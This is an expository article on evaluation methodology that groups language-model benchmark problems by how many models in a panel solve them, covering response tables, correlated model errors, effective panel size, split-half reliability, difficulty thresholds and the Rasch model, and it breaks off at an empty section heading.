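# Grouping benchmark problems by how many language models solve them

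## What the correct-answer count is and what an average leaves out

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Evaluators run a model on every problem, mark each answer right or wrong, and publish the share of correct answers, called the model's aggregate accuracy. Aggregate accuracy counts every problem equally, which makes models easy to rank, but two models can have the same score while solving quite different problems.

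Grouping problems by how many models solve them recovers some of the information that an average leaves out. An evaluator runs a panel of models on the benchmark and records each problem's correct-answer count, which is the number of models that solve it. Problems with similar counts form a difficulty group, such as easy, medium or hard, and the evaluator reports accuracy separately for each group. Difficulty here comes from the panel's answers, so a problem that looks very hard to a person counts as easy if nearly every model solves it.

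### The response table

The correct-answer count comes from a response table, which has one row for each agent and one column for each problem. An agent is whatever produces one answer per problem, usually a model. A cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, presents this table as the form that every evaluation, however complex, ends up in. Here is a small invented example.

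| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total correct | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50.0% |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50.0% |
| Agent 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 33.3% |
| **Correct-answer count** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 | |

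Averaging along a row gives an agent's aggregate accuracy. Agent 1 has four correct answers out of six, so its accuracy is 66.7%. Adding down a column gives a problem's correct-answer count. Four agents solve P2, so its count is 4. The rows and the columns both add up to 16 correct answers, because the counts group by problem the same answers that the averages group by agent.

Agents 1 and 2 have the same score in the last column of the table, but Agent 1 solves P4, which two other agents also solve, while Agent 2 solves P5, which no other agent solves. The column sums also lose information, because a correct-answer count records how many agents solved a problem but not which ones. P3 and P4 both have a count of 3, but only Agent 1 solves both.

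P1 and P6 do not affect the ranking, since P1 adds one correct answer to every row and P6, which no agent solves, adds none. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) gives a formula for how many pairs of agents a problem separates, meaning that one agent in the pair solves it and the other does not. If k out of n agents solve the problem, it separates k(n − k) pairs. Of the ten pairs that five agents form, P2 and P5 each separate four, P3 and P4 each separate six, and P1 and P6 separate none.

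Pall applied the formula to twelve language models and 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models solved 143 of the questions and no model solved another 5, so 148 questions (36.5%) did not separate any pair of models. The 134 questions solved by four to nine models made up a third of the benchmark but accounted for 68.9% of the pairwise separations. A reader who sees "406 questions" under a leaderboard would probably not guess that a third of them affect the ranking so much.

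Real tables can be much larger. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of software bugs from real open-source projects, and the table on Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has 134 rows and 500 columns, or 67,000 cells. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* holds 92.1 million individual responses from 270 benchmarks, so an evaluator may be able to start from existing results without running any models.

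Some of these tables have gaps. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but according to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, only 88.8% of the cells hold a result, because the older models were not run on the newer problems. A count of 40 correct answers is a 56% success rate if all 72 models were run on the problem, but 89% if only 45 were. Dividing by the number of attempts helps but doesn't make the problems fully comparable, because the models that were run on the newer problems are mostly newer and tend to be stronger.

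### What the count measures depends on the agent

"Agent" can mean a distinct model, one run of a model, or one member of a system in which several models work together. The result means something different in each case, even though the arithmetic is the same.

Usually each row is a different model, and the count measures how widely the models share the ability to solve a problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran twelve models from six providers on 3,076 medical exam questions and counted how many models got each one right. For software and web tasks, however, a row is normally a model plus its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and lets it recover from errors. If one strong model appears with several scaffolds, a problem that suits that model can have a fairly high count even if few other models solve it.

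If each row is a separate run of one model, the count measures how reliably the model solves the problem. Seven correct answers in ten runs suggest that it succeeds about 70% of the time. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) uses such rows, treating each run as a "pseudo-participant" alongside human participants. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), the rows are successive runs of one LLM-based product that kept evolving, so the count reflects changes to the product as well as chance.

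When the rows are the members of a voting or debating system, the count is the number of members who have the right answer before the system combines their answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal also used their twelve models this way, and a majority vote of all twelve scored 88.0%, against 88.3% for the best single model. If five of the twelve solve a question, it counts as moderately hard for current models when the twelve are treated as a panel. When they vote as a committee, the right answer gets five votes, so it loses if the other seven members agree on one wrong answer but can win if they split their votes among several wrong answers.

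These meanings are easy to confuse. A count of 1 out of 5 can come from five models, one of which always solves the problem while the others never do. It can also come from five runs of a single model that has a one-in-five chance of solving the problem each time. A developer choosing a model would want to know which is the case, but the count alone doesn't show this.

### Two systems with the same average

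Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, grouped by how many models in a panel solve them into 70 easy, 20 medium and 10 hard. Two new systems, A and B, then take the test. Neither was in the panel, because otherwise its own answers would help determine which problems count as hard.

| Group | Problems | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 95% | 90% |
| Medium | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| Hard | 10 | 0% | 35% |
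| **Aggregate accuracy** | 100 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| **Mean of the three groups** | | 51.7% | 61.7% |

Aggregate accuracy weights each group by its share of the problems. A scores 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.10 × 0 = 78.5, and B scores 0.70 × 90 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.10 × 35 = 78.5. Fractional counts, such as A's 66.5 correct easy problems, can be read as averages over repeated runs. A's five-point lead on the 70 easy problems adds 3.5 correct answers, and B's 35-point lead on the 10 hard ones adds the same number. A therefore has the same aggregate accuracy as B, even though A never solves a hard problem and B solves about a third of them.

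Weighting the three groups equally breaks the tie: (95 + 60 + 0) / 3 is 51.7, and (90 + 60 + 35) / 3 is 61.7. These averages shouldn't be treated as the true scores, because equal weighting makes one hard problem count as much as seven easy ones, so a single lucky answer in the hard group moves the total by 3.3 points. If the system's future work will be mostly easy problems, like the benchmark, then 78.5% is a fair forecast for both. The three group accuracies are more informative than a single average, and reporting them lets readers apply whatever weights suit their purpose.

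Ties like this occur in real data. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined results from a 2024 public leaderboard on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on 5,761 problems, a gap of seven answers. OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives correctly, and Smaug at logical deduction with three objects.

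Another pair in the same data was two variants of the Mistral 7B model, whose total scores were only four correct answers apart on 250 problems about humorous misspellings of names. One led by roughly 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other led by roughly 35 when it was C. Grouping by correct-answer count could well miss the contrasts in both pairs, since problems of different types, or with different correct letters, may have identical counts. The count is one way to break down an average, and it is useful for questions about difficulty.

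### Where difficulty labels come from

Evaluators have long sorted problems by difficulty without using a panel of models. Many rely on annotators' judgments of how hard a question looks, or on measures of human performance, such as the time a person needs to trace the outline of an object in an image. But the same problems may not be hard for models. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and usage, human annotators labelled each question as easy, medium or hard. Median model accuracy was 58% on the easy questions, 50% on the medium and 54% on the hard.

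Other labels come from the structure of the problem. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) sorts the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K benchmark by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. The average accuracy of three small models falls from 91.2% at one or two steps to 66.7% at seven or more. Pall labelled the financial questions by the number of reasoning steps, but accuracy declined steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models.

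The third source is the panel's answers. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026), a set of benchmarks for minority languages in China, uses the count directly for one family of its tasks. A problem is "very hard" if at most 2 of 14 models solve it and "very easy" if at least 12 do.

This practice comes from classical test theory, the older branch of the science of testing, which describes each exam question by the proportion of test-takers who answer it correctly, usually written p. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, a textbook chapter, calculates this proportion, called the difficulty index, as 0.55 for a question that 55 of 100 people pass. Despite the name, a higher index means an easier question. For a panel of n agents, p is the correct-answer count divided by n. *EduArt* (2026) applies the same statistic to language models on 871 art history questions,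 of which 195 have a p of at least 0.90 and 25 have a p below 0.10.

The statistic's main weakness carries over to model evaluation. A proportion correct depends on the test-takers as well as the question. The same algebra question might have a p of 0.9 among engineering students and 0.3 among twelve-year-olds. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines difficulty relative to a reference population, which may consist of people or AI systems. Its simplest measure is the average error across that population, 1 − p. According to the paper, one odd system that fails on easy problems and solves some hard ones can make this average unstable. The standard response to both weaknesses is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of problems and the ability of test-takers together.

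### The images that every network got right

A clear early example of what these counts can show comes from image recognition. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding et al., 2021) compared the answers of 11 very different neural networks on each image in the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs to sort into 1,000 categories. All 11 networks classified the same 46.0% of the images correctly, and all 11 got another 11.5% wrong. Any difference in accuracy between two of the networks therefore comes from the remaining 42.5%.

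Chance does not produce extremes of that size. If 11 networks each got 70% of the images right and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right on about 2% of the images (0.7 to the eleventh power) and all wrong on fewer than one image in the whole set. Meding and colleagues compared their counts with the spread that independent errors would give, and found that the networks clearly tended to get the same images right and the same images wrong.

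On the full set, agreement between the networks was about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns of error and 0 means only the overlap expected by chance between two networks with the same accuracies. Removing the two unanimous groups brought agreement down towards 0.

Suppose two networks are both right on the 46.0% of images that every network in the panel got right and both wrong on the 11.5% that every network got wrong, and a separate coin toss decides whether each network is right on each remaining image. Their results match on 57.5% plus half of 42.5%, or 78.75% of all images. Each network is right 67.25% of the time, so they would match on about 56% by chance alone. The agreement score is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, which is (78.75 − 56) / (100 − 56), or roughly 0.52. This moderate score comes entirely from images on which no pair of networks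 in the panel could have differed. Without those images, the score is zero, as it should be when the results are independent.

Part of the drop comes from the procedure itself, because removing every unanimous image lowers agreement among the rest. The low figure therefore does not prove that the networks work in unrelated ways, but the drop does show that the high figure came largely from the unanimous images. One passage of the paper, however, describes the unanimous groups as images on which "all except one model" agree. Under that looser definition, the discarded images would still distinguish some pairs of networks. By the formula above, an image that 10 of 11 networks classify correctly distinguishes 10 of the 55 pairs.

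Language models in 2026 show a similar pattern. In the medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models solved 1,448 of the 3,076 questions (47.1%), and 107 (3.5%) were solved by none. Differences in the models' overall accuracy therefore come entirely from the other 1,521 questions, and a one-point gap in overall accuracy is a gap of about two points on those questions. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), which tests six models on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling, reports that 44.86% of questions were solved by all six and 8.19% by none. All six models solved 58.8% of the questions on theory and 25.3% of those that apply the theory to a case.

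Whether an image counts as "trivial" or "impossible" depends on the particular panel of models. When Meding and colleagues replaced their 11 assorted networks with 13 variants of a single design, ResNet-18, 48.2% of images were solved by all, 14.3% by none, and 37.5% were contested. Surprisingly, the variants disagreed on almost as many images as the assorted networks had, so a large contested group is weak evidence that a panel is diverse.

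## Choosing the panel of models and the number of runs

The panel should depend on what the difficulty groups are for. An evaluator who wants to know which problems are hard for current models needs a panel of current models, while someone studying progress over several years needs older ones too. Both also have to decide how many models to run, how many times to run each one, and what to do about models that resemble each other.

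### Which models, and how wide a range of ability

Suppose weak models solve problems X, Y and Z 50%, 12% and 2% of the time, while strong models solve them 98%, 88% and 50% of the time. These invented rates give the following average number of solvers per problem for three panels of ten models.

| Panel | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weak models | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Ten strong models | 9.8 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
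| Five of each | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The weak panel puts both Y and Z near zero, and the strong panel puts both X and Y near ten. The mixed panel spaces the three problems evenly, so a wide range of ability is a sensible default. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance exam questions, uses 17 models with overall accuracies from 52% to 85%. But if all the systems under study are strong, the strong panel is better, because it separates Y from Z by 3.8 answers instead of 2.4.

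Panels also go out of date. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, its successor. The newer models score markedly higher even though their exam is harder, so a problem that only 3 of 20 models solved in 2023 may be easy for a 2026 panel.

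Closely related models can skew the counts. If six of ten models are versions of one base model and always succeed or fail together, a problem's count is at least 6 when they succeed and at most 4 when they fail. The panel then gives only five separate results per problem.

### How many models

Even a well-chosen panel is a sample. If a fraction p of a very large pool of comparable models would solve a problem, the share of n independently chosen models that solve it will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. The table shows the standard error for p = 1/2.

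| Independent models | Standard error | Chance that at most a fifth solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 18.75% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 5.5% |
| 17 | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.001% |

If each of five models independently has a 50% chance of solving a problem, all 32 combinations of successes and failures are equally likely. At most one model solves the problem in 6 of them, or 18.75% of the time, and at least four models solve it just as often. In a benchmark with 100 such problems, about 19 will look hard and another 19 will look easy. Halving the standard error of the estimated solve rate takes four times as many models.

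A count of zero is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. If 45% of models can solve a problem, there is still a 5% chance that none of the models in a panel of five will solve it. With a panel of 17, the chance is about the same for a problem that 16% of models can solve.

Benchmarks often have thousands of problems but only a few dozen models, whereas school exams usually have far more test-takers than questions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that the precision of difficulty estimates depends mainly on the number of distinct models, so adding problems doesn't help much. They propose recording the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, where available, instead of only a 1 or a 0. In their simulations, adding models with such probabilities improved the difficulty estimates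 more than adding models with right-or-wrong results. However, many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no directly comparable probability.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets more information from each model by recording which wrong option it chose. This produced useful estimates from only five models, whereas flexible methods based on right-or-wrong results became unstable with small panels. The approach only works for multiple-choice questions.

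### Why models are not independent

The standard errors above assume that models succeed or fail on a problem independently of one another, but models share training data, designs and sometimes whole base models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also asked 20 models to rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

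Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of models actually agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement is probably because one wrong option is more tempting than the rest.

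When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. In a regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both miss, and this rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only 2 points on HELM, but it adds 7 on the Hugging Face data, where a shared architecture adds another 8. A panel of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than it looks. One HELM pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

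The count for each problem depends on whether models miss the same questions, which these figures don't directly measure. A response table records only whether each answer is right or wrong, and two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, yet rarely miss the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that covers both kinds of overlap. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks and calculated how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They then subtracted the agreement expected by chance, given the models' error rates and how attractive each question's wrong answers were.

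On Tieman and Markou's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs of models with the most similar patterns of text averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. They measured this similarity on unrelated writing tasks by checking how much better a program compressed two models' texts when it handled them together. The association is modest, but it could help an evaluator choose between candidate models before running the benchmark.

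### The effective panel size

A panel with correlated errors carries the information of a smaller number of independent models. Let r be the average correlation between two models' right-or-wrong results across the problems. It is 1 if they always succeed and fail together and 0 if their results are unrelated. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effect on the share of correct answers. Each of the n results has a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share:

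p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent models would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the panel is worth this many of them:

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. For 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective size was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

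As n grows, the effective size approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. The first five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added only 0.22. Varying the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers barely changed the effective size, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Restricting the panel to one judge per family did not help either. Kohli kept the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, and the effective size fell to 1.93. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, slightly above the 0.39 average for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different families. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models make similar errors.

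An evaluator can also estimate the panel's effective size from the spread of the vote counts. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) did this for five models that classified software packages. The variance of the counts was 1.17, compared with 0.378 if the votes had been independent. The ratio is 3.1, so the effective size was 5 / 3.1, or about 1.6 models. But this method assumes that every package has the same chance of getting a vote, so real differences between packages also lower the estimate.

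The same caution applies to r when the purpose is to sort problems. Models fail together partly because some problems are hard for all of them, and the count is meant to detect this shared difficulty. If the models' results were entirely unrelated, counts would differ only by chance. The effective size of 2.18 is therefore the right figure when nine independent results are needed, but it understates how useful the panel is for finding hard problems.

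Kohli tried to separate the two causes by dividing the items into thirds according to how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each model's errors within each third. The average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. The rest could come from items that are hard only for models or from mistakes that current models have learned from similar training, and a response table alone isn't enough to distinguish these.

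### How many runs of each model

Running a model again is often easier than adding a new one, but an extra run is as informative as an extra model only if every model has the same chance of solving the problem. If some models always solve a problem and the rest never do, rerunning the same five models will give the same count every time, even if those five are unrepresentative.

When a model attempts the same problem several times, it often passes every run or fails every run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, so by the formula above, five runs give as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.744), or about 1.26, independent results. For the median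 model, unlimited repetition would narrow the uncertainty around its overall score by at most 14%. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to find out how unstable the answers are. They used a fairly low randomness setting, and runs would probably differ more at a higher one.

Each model should still have only one row in the response table. A model that solves a problem in three of five runs can add 0.6 to that problem's count, whereas five separate rows would give it five times the influence of a model with one run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case of this mistake, in which a model gives identical answers every time. Rerunning it adds no evidence, but if a test treats the reruns as independent, enough of them can make any difference between two models look statistically significant.

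A model's answers can vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, is set to zero. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and found variation at that setting.

Extra runs may be more useful if each uses a different prompt. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested models with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. For each model, they calculated the reliability of the problems' difficulty, the share of the differences between problems that is signal rather than noise from the prompt. With a single combination of wording and order, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. Starting from 0.65, averaging over four combinations would raise it to about 0.88.

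The number of solved examples in the prompt should stay fixed, because changing it can reverse rankings. On one set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two.

### Shared seeds and shared examples

Repeated runs can also create false patterns across problems. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small models answer the same questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that a model got right on the same runs and wrong on the others. A fixed model's knowledge can't cause such groups, because that knowledge doesn't change between runs.

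Ali detected no such groups in twelve experiments in which every answer had its own random seed, the number that starts the sampler's random choices. The test would have missed many small clusters of questions, but it could detect weak patterns spread over many questions.

Clear patterns appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed. The sampler used the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favoured the letter B favoured it throughout the pass. Questions with B as the correct answer came out right together, and the others tended to come out wrong. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the total number of correct answers per pass looked normal, and an evaluator who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the pattern. With only a few runs, a lucky seed could push a whole set of questions into the easy group because of their answer letter.

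Sharing the solved examples within a pass had a similar effect. Ali drew five new examples for each pass and put them before every question in that pass. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its results still agreed more between passes that shared an example. Using a separate seed for each answer fixes the problem with seeds.

Ali also compared 24 different models on 500 questions. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was again a preference for certain answer letters, and much of it came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. Ali therefore recommends moving the options through all four positions and counting a question as correct only if the model is right every time. A marginal pattern remained under this scoring, and Ali traced it partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B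 with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Weighting similar models

Duplicate models can change a problem's solve rate substantially. Suppose the 20 strongest models in a panel of 30 solve a problem and the 10 weakest fail, so the solve rate is 67%. Adding two copies of each weak model increases the panel to 50 and lowers the solve rate to 40%, although the copies add no new information about the problem.

*RankLLM* (2026) ran this test on its own difficulty score, which gives less weight to failures by weak models that fail often. The scores before and after adding 20 weak copies had a correlation of 0.997. But such a score isn't a simple count, so a reader can't tell from it how many models solved a problem.

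A simpler approach follows the principle in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) that near-identical items should share their weight. If six of ten models belong to one family and the other four are unrelated, each of the six gets a weight of one sixth and each of the other four gets a weight of one. If all six fail a problem and the other four solve it, its solve rate is 40% unweighted and 80% weighted.

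Deciding what counts as a family is difficult. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) started with 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of base family and size. Weighting the 50 combinations equally would be very different from weighting the 869 models equally.

The evaluator should remove exact copies of a model. Whether to weight the remaining related models depends on how similar their results are. Among Kohli's judges, models from the same family were hardly more correlated than the rest, so weighting by family would discard information for little benefit. If related models nearly always succeed and fail together, the evaluator should weight them and also report the unweighted counts.

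### Checking the panel by splitting it in half

Split-half reliability tests whether a panel is large enough. The evaluator randomly divides the models into two halves, calculates each problem's solve rate in each half, and measures the correlation between the two sets of rates. If the correlation is low, the counts are mostly noise. A single split can produce a high correlation by chance, so *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) repeats the procedure with ten random splits.

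The correlation between two halves of the panel understates the full panel's reliability, because each half has fewer models. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the correlation is h, the full panel's estimated reliability is 2h / (1 + h), so a correlation of 0.70 gives an estimate of 0.82. More generally, the estimated reliability of a panel of n models is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between pairs of models.

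The general version gives a reliability of 0.85 for Kohli's nine judges. Two panels of nine similar models would therefore largely agree on which items are hard, even though each panel is equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Raising the reliability to 0.95 would take about 30 such models, which would still be equivalent to only 2.4 independent votes.

A panel large enough to sort problems by difficulty may be too small to estimate other statistics, such as discrimination, which is how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones. Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models into two halves of 500, and the difficulty estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.992. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) split 102 models into halves of 51, and the discrimination estimates had an average correlation of only 0.61.

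Splitting the models at random often puts near-duplicates in opposite halves, which raises the correlation between them. If every model had an identical twin in the other half, the correlation would be perfect even with three models in each. The 0.992 correlation from Paquin and Jain therefore shows that another sample from the same leaderboard would give nearly the same difficulties, but models of a different kind might not. Keeping each model family together in one half makes the test stricter.

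Leaving out one model at a time is a much weaker check, because any two sets of counts that share 11 of 12 models will look alike. Even if all twelve models answered by tossing a coin, the counts from eleven of them would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the counts from all twelve. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) re-estimated difficulty twelve times, leaving out a different one of its twelve models each time, and took the stable results as support for the size of the panel.

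## Turning counts into difficulty groups

Once every problem has a count, the evaluator must decide which counts to group together. Suppose a panel of nine models has answered a benchmark of 200 problems, and two new systems, C and D, each solve 146 of them (73%). These invented figures show how many problems have each count and how many of those each system solves.

| Correct-answer count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
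|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Solved by C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 36 | 57 |
| Solved by D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 37 | 58 |

### Where to cut the scale

The evaluator could report all ten counts separately. This loses no information and needs no thresholds, but the groups are small. If a system has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems, its accuracy on them has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the gap between C and D at a count of 4 could easily be due to chance.

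Most evaluators therefore merge counts into groups, either by setting fixed thresholds, such as one third and two thirds of the models, or by making the groups about equal in size. The table shows three such rules applied to the same counts.

| Rule | Group | Counts | Problems | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: at most a third. Easy: more than two thirds | Hard | 0–3 | 40 | 25.0% | 32.5% |
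| | Medium | 4–6 | 40 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| | Easy | 7–9 | 120 | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| Hard: less than a third. Easy: at least two thirds | Hard | 0–2 | 30 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| | Medium | 3–5 | 35 | 51.4% | 37.1% |
| | Easy | 6–9 | 135 | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Groups of similar size | Hard | 0–5 | 65 | 36.9% | 33.8% |
| | Medium | 6–8 | 75 | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| | Easy | 9 | 60 | 95.0% | 96.7% |

D is better on hard problems with fixed thresholds, but C is better when the groups are of similar size, because the hard group then includes problems that four or five of the nine models solve, and C does well on those. The first two rules differ only in where they put problems that exactly a third or two thirds of the panel solve, yet C's accuracy on medium problems drops from 65% to 51%.

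Fixed thresholds keep the same meaning across benchmarks, but they can produce very uneven groups. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 35,550 questions using different panels of models. A panel of large models made 58% of the questions look trivially easy, while panels of only small or only medium-sized models made more than 30% look impossible. Dividing the problems into groups of similar size avoids this and leaves a reasonable number in each group for measuring accuracy. But "hard" then means only the hardest third of that benchmark, and those problems may still be easy.

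Any threshold puts some problems in the wrong group by chance, especially when the panel is small. The evaluator should choose the thresholds before looking at the new systems' results and publish the accuracy at every count so that readers can regroup the problems.

The fourth option is to plot accuracy against the share of the panel that solves each problem, which requires no boundaries between groups. However, equal steps in the count are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Statisticians often convert a share to log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures. With a panel of nine, going from four to five solvers raises the log-odds by 0.45, going from seven to eight raises them by 0.83, and at nine they are infinite. Item response theory builds on this scale.

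### The Rasch model

The simplest version of item response theory is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability that a language model with ability θ solves a problem with difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and the formula describes an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. A language model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 12% if it is two units below. The chance depends only on the difference between θ and b, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

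To fit the Rasch model, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed response table most probable. Most programs also treat extreme values as unlikely, because otherwise a problem that no language model solves would get an infinite difficulty estimate.

### Whether it matters which models fail

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* rejects the plain failure rate as a measure of difficulty. It argues that difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are as well as on how many fail, and it uses the one-parameter (Rasch) model for this reason. But if the response table is complete, the Rasch model takes no account of which models fail. It gives two problems the same difficulty if the same number of models fail them, even when one defeats the best models and so seems harder.

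To see why, let x be 1 if language model j solves problem i and 0 if it does not. The probability of that result is

exp(x(θⱼ − bᵢ)) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

With x = 1 this is the Rasch formula, and with x = 0 it is one minus the Rasch formula. The likelihood of the whole table is the product of these probabilities over all its cells. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so θⱼ appears once for every problem that model j solves, and −bᵢ appears once for every model that solves problem i:

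L = exp(Σ rⱼθⱼ − Σ cᵢbᵢ) / Π (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here rⱼ is the number of problems that model j solves, cᵢ is the correct-answer count of problem i, and the product Π runs over all cells. The denominator doesn't depend on the answers, so they affect the likelihood only through the row totals rⱼ and the column totals cᵢ. Two problems with the same count must therefore get the same difficulty.

Setting the derivative with respect to bᵢ to zero gives the best-fitting difficulty:

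cᵢ = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

The right-hand side adds up every model's chance of solving the problem, so the fitted difficulty is the value at which the expected number of solvers equals the actual number. The expected number falls as difficulty rises, so a higher count means a lower fitted difficulty, and the Rasch model puts the problems in the same order as the plain count.

If five language models have abilities 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, any problem that two of them solve has a fitted difficulty of about 0.59, whether the two strongest or the two weakest solve it.

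The same result holds if every model attempts every problem equally often, with the number of correct runs replacing the count. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* assumes in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve, but this does not change the order of the problems, because the assumption is the same for each one. On a complete table without a correction for guessing, the paper's method therefore gives the same order as the failure rate, which the paper rejects. The distances between problems do change, but any threshold on the difficulty scale is still equivalent to a threshold on the count.

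### When the objection is right

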